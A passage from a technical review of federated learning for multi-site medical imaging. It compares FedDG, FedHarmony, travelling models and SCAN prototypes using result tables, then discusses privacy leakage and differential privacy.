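| Outlining the prostate in MRI (Dice) | 5 hospitals or collections | FedDG | 0.856 | 0.874 |
| Finding tumour in lymph-node slides (accuracy) | 3 hospitals, split among 100 clients | FedDG | 95% | 86–87% |
| Naming objects in photos and drawings (accuracy) | 3 image styles | Generalization adjustment | 82.3% | 83.6% |
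| Naming objects in a larger collection (accuracy) | 5 image styles | Generalization adjustment | 57.3% | 60.2% |

Liu and colleagues left out each source in turn, and FedDG beat plain averaging every time, by 0.012 to 0.027 on the prostate task. But the best competing method, which also trains the network to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the images, scored 0.861 on the eye task and 0.863 on the prostate task without sharing any spectra. The advantage that could justify sharing them is therefore only about 0.01.

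The slide result comes from Bai and colleagues, who compared 14 methods on seven datasets, mostly with 100 clients. They chose each model on one held-out source and tested it on another. No method clearly beat plain averaging on the slides, and FedDG was much worse, possibly because it was designed for segmentation rather than classification. When each client held slides from several hospitals, IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO could run as intended, but they only matched averaging, at 95%. That left little room for improvement, and splitting three hospitals among 100 clients is artificial. *FedStain* (2026) proposes using statistics of the tissue stains instead.

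The only evidence for generalization adjustment comes from everyday images. Across three such benchmarks, it raised average accuracy from 63.1% to 65.1%. Giving every client equal weight achieved about a third of that gain, reaching 63.8%. Mixing amplitudes, the core of FedDG, reached 63.7%.

A new site can differ too much from the clients for a model trained on their data to work there. *Novel Methods for Catheter and Guidewire Segmentation in X-ray Fluoroscopy* (2026) held out each of four sites in turn and added synthetic images to the training. This improved on plain averaging, but every method had a Dice score of only 0.02 to 0.03 at the site with the worst simulated image quality, where the instruments were almost invisible against the background.

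### Simulating the other hospitals' features

Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2022) adapted their adversarial unlearning to federated training in *FedHarmony*. Each hospital shares the mean and standard deviation of every feature the network computes from its images. To train the scanner classifier, a hospital combines its real features with simulated ones, drawn at random from normal distributions with the other hospitals' means and standard deviations. This gives the classifier examples for every hospital, and the confusion loss can then remove the scanner information it detects.

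FedHarmony also gives each hospital equal weight and penalizes local parameters that drift too far from the shared ones. Dinsdale and colleagues tested it on predicting age from brain scans at four ABIDE sites. The errors below are averages over the four sites.

| Training | Age error (years) | Site accuracy (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| One site only (New York) | 5.13 | 95% |
| All images pooled | 3.70 | 86% |
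| Federated averaging | 3.69 | 64% |
| Averaging with the drift penalty | 3.61 | 62% |
| Averaging with equal weights | 4.06 | 42% |
| Unlearning with equal weights, no drift penalty | 3.75 | 34% |
| FedHarmony | 3.42 | 29% |

Federated averaging predicted age as well as pooled training did, but the site could still be identified from its features well above chance. FedHarmony removed most of that site information and reduced the age error by 0.27 years. Equal weights alone made the age estimates worse, unlike in the tests on everyday images.

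The test set had only 84 people, all from the four participating sites. In another experiment, Trinity College Dublin supplied scans without ages. The error on Trinity's scans was 4.69 years, compared with 5.96 for averaging with the drift penalty, but the test set included only ten people from Trinity. Because training used Trinity's feature statistics, the experiment tests performance at a hospital that joins without labels, not at an unseen one.

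The simulation ignores correlations between features, much as ComBat does. At each hospital, only the real local features are correlated, so the classifier could learn to separate real features from simulated ones instead of learning about scanners. Dinsdale and colleagues measured site accuracy with a newly trained classifier, so the low accuracy suggests that this did not ruin the method.

### A model that travels

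HarmonyTM, which Souza and colleagues tested on their Parkinson's collection from 83 centres, avoids sharing feature statistics. The centres take turns training one model and pass it on together with its scanner classifier. Each centre runs the usual three steps of unlearning with the confusion loss. A centre may have only one scanner type, but the classifier has also been trained at the earlier centres. After all 83 centres have had a turn, they repeat the cycle in a new order, for 30 rounds of unlearning and 2,490 turns in total.

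| Training | Parkinson's accuracy | Parkinson's AUC | Scanner accuracy (23 types) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled images, before unlearning | 75% | 0.79 | 65% |
| Pooled images, after unlearning | 74% | 0.81 | 30% |
| Travelling model, before unlearning | 72% | 0.78 | 54% |
| Travelling model, after unlearning | 76% | 0.82 | 30% |

The remaining 30% may be mostly guesswork, because after unlearning the classifier named one of two common Siemens scanners for most scans, and those two made up 37.5% of the test set. The diagnostic gain is less certain, because unlearning did not improve accuracy with pooled images. The travelling model detected more patients (83% instead of 67%) but cleared fewer healthy people (69% instead of 75%). Souza and colleagues report no test at a centre left out of training.

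### Small hospitals and hospitals with several scanners

A travelling model suits small centres because it avoids averaging in separate copies that have overfitted to three or four scans. FedHarmony's statistics are less reliable at small centres because the error in a feature's estimated mean is typically the feature's standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of scans. The error is half a standard deviation with four scans and about a sixth with 35, the smallest training group in FedHarmony's test.

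Centres with a single diagnosis cause problems for both FedHarmony and travelling models. Such a centre's feature means reflect the disease as well as the scanner, so FedHarmony could remove the effects of both. A travelling model trains only on healthy people at some centres and only on patients at others. Souza and colleagues suggest that these single-group batches may explain why the travelling model's results for the two groups were less balanced than those from training on pooled images.

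Hospitals with several scanners need a finer label than the hospital itself. If a feature averages 0 on one machine and 10 on another, and the hospital uses both equally, its overall mean is 5. Features simulated around that mean would resemble neither machine's images. FedBN's local normalization has the same weakness when a hospital keeps one set of values for all its machines. HarmonyTM uses the scanner type as its label, so it can separate machines within a centre, such as the three Siemens models at one site in the Alzheimer's project. A hospital could also calculate FedHarmony's statistics separately for each machine, but with smaller groups the statistics would be noisier and reveal more about individual patients.

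### Adapting to a hospital instead

In *SCAN* (November 2026), Dhinagar, Pendam and colleagues first trained a vision-language model to match brain scans with short captions giving age, sex and diagnosis. They used 4,773 scans from 60 sites, then froze the model. Their method does not try to make one model work everywhere.

A new site uses a fifth of its labelled scans to calculate a prototype for each diagnosis, which is the average feature vector of the scans with that diagnosis. The method compares each further scan with the prototypes and weights the result equally with the frozen model's prediction. The table gives the AUC for telling patients from controls at seven unseen sites.

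| Site and disease | Controls / patients used for prototypes | Frozen model | With local prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62, Alzheimer's | 83 / 37 | 0.833 | 0.863 |
| 75, Alzheimer's | 26 / 20 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| 63, stroke | 5 / 12 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| 72, epilepsy | 52 / 28 | 0.625 | 0.729 |
| 68, epilepsy | 15 / 6 | 0.598 | 0.684 |
| 73, epilepsy | 12 / 9 | 0.508 | 0.762 |
| 64, epilepsy | 7 / 7 | 0.570 | 0.427 |
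| Average | – | 0.710 | 0.757 |

Local prototypes helped most where the frozen model was weak. The gains were statistically significant at sites 62, 72 and 73. Performance dropped at site 64, though not significantly, apparently because seven scans per group were too few. A small classifier trained on the same scans did about as well on average (0.759), so the prototypes' main advantage is convenience.

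Information from other sites was much less useful. Adding prototypes from the original 60 sites to the local ones reduced the average AUC from 0.757 to 0.732. Dhinagar and colleagues then added prototypes from other new sites with the same disease, which changed the AUC by −0.056 to +0.020 without privacy protection and by −0.007 to +0.002 with it. A hospital with enough labelled scans may therefore gain more from adapting the model to its own images than from using another hospital's summaries, but this doesn't help a hospital without labels.

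### What the shared information reveals

FedDG shares one spectrum for every image, so each entry in its bank belongs to one patient. Liu and colleagues state that nobody can reconstruct the image from its amplitudes alone, and *Frequency-Based Federated Domain Generalization for Polyp Segmentation* (2024) describes images rebuilt that way as unrecognizable. A spectrum could still identify a patient, because someone who already had a copy of the scan could calculate its spectrum and look for a match. Bai and colleagues also consider sharing spectra a privacy concern.

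Hospitals could reduce this risk by sharing only the low frequencies. FedDG mixes a central square about 2% as wide as the spectrum, which holds roughly 0.04% of the values. These values still reveal something about the hospital because they describe the brightness and contrast of its images.

FedHarmony's means and standard deviations describe groups, which is safer when the groups are large. Dinsdale and colleagues' claim that such statistics contain no identifying information about individuals is too strong for small centres. If a centre has two scans and reports a feature mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 (dividing by the number of scans), the two values must be 3 and 7. Several centres in the Parkinson's collection supplied only two scans. Dinsdale and colleagues also warn that images may be recoverable from individual features, and they recommend combining their method with standard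 privacy protection.

Sharing only parameters does not fully protect privacy, because a model's updates can leak information about the patients used for training. If a travelling model visits a very small centre, another centre that knows the parameters before and after the visit could study a change that depends on only a few patients.

SCAN adds random noise to the sum and count behind each prototype before a site shares them. This gives differential privacy, which means that adding or removing one scan changes the probability of any shared result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a very small allowance. The factor is about 55 for ε = 4 and 2.7 for ε = 1. The guarantee applies to each scan, so it fully protects a patient only if that patient contributed one scan. It does not cover the frozen model or the prototypes from the original 60 sites.

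Dhinagar and colleagues tried to infer from the prototypes whether a particular scan had contributed to them. Their attack had an average AUC of 0.524 on unprotected prototypes and 0.520 at ε = 4, both close to chance. It reached 0.704 for one unprotected group, so the average understates the risk for that group, and a better attack might succeed more often.

The noise probably explains why protected prototypes from other sites had so little effect. Each prototype has 768 numbers, and at ε = 4 the noise added to each number has a standard deviation of 1.53, so the noise vector has a typical length of 1.53 × √768, or about 42. The sum of a group's feature vectors can't be longer than its number of scans, and only two of the 14 groups had more than 42 scans. At ε = 1, the method also discards any group whose noisy count is below about 16, which removed roughly half the prototypes. Small hospitals,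 which have the most to gain from others' data, can therefore contribute very little of their own under strong privacy protection.
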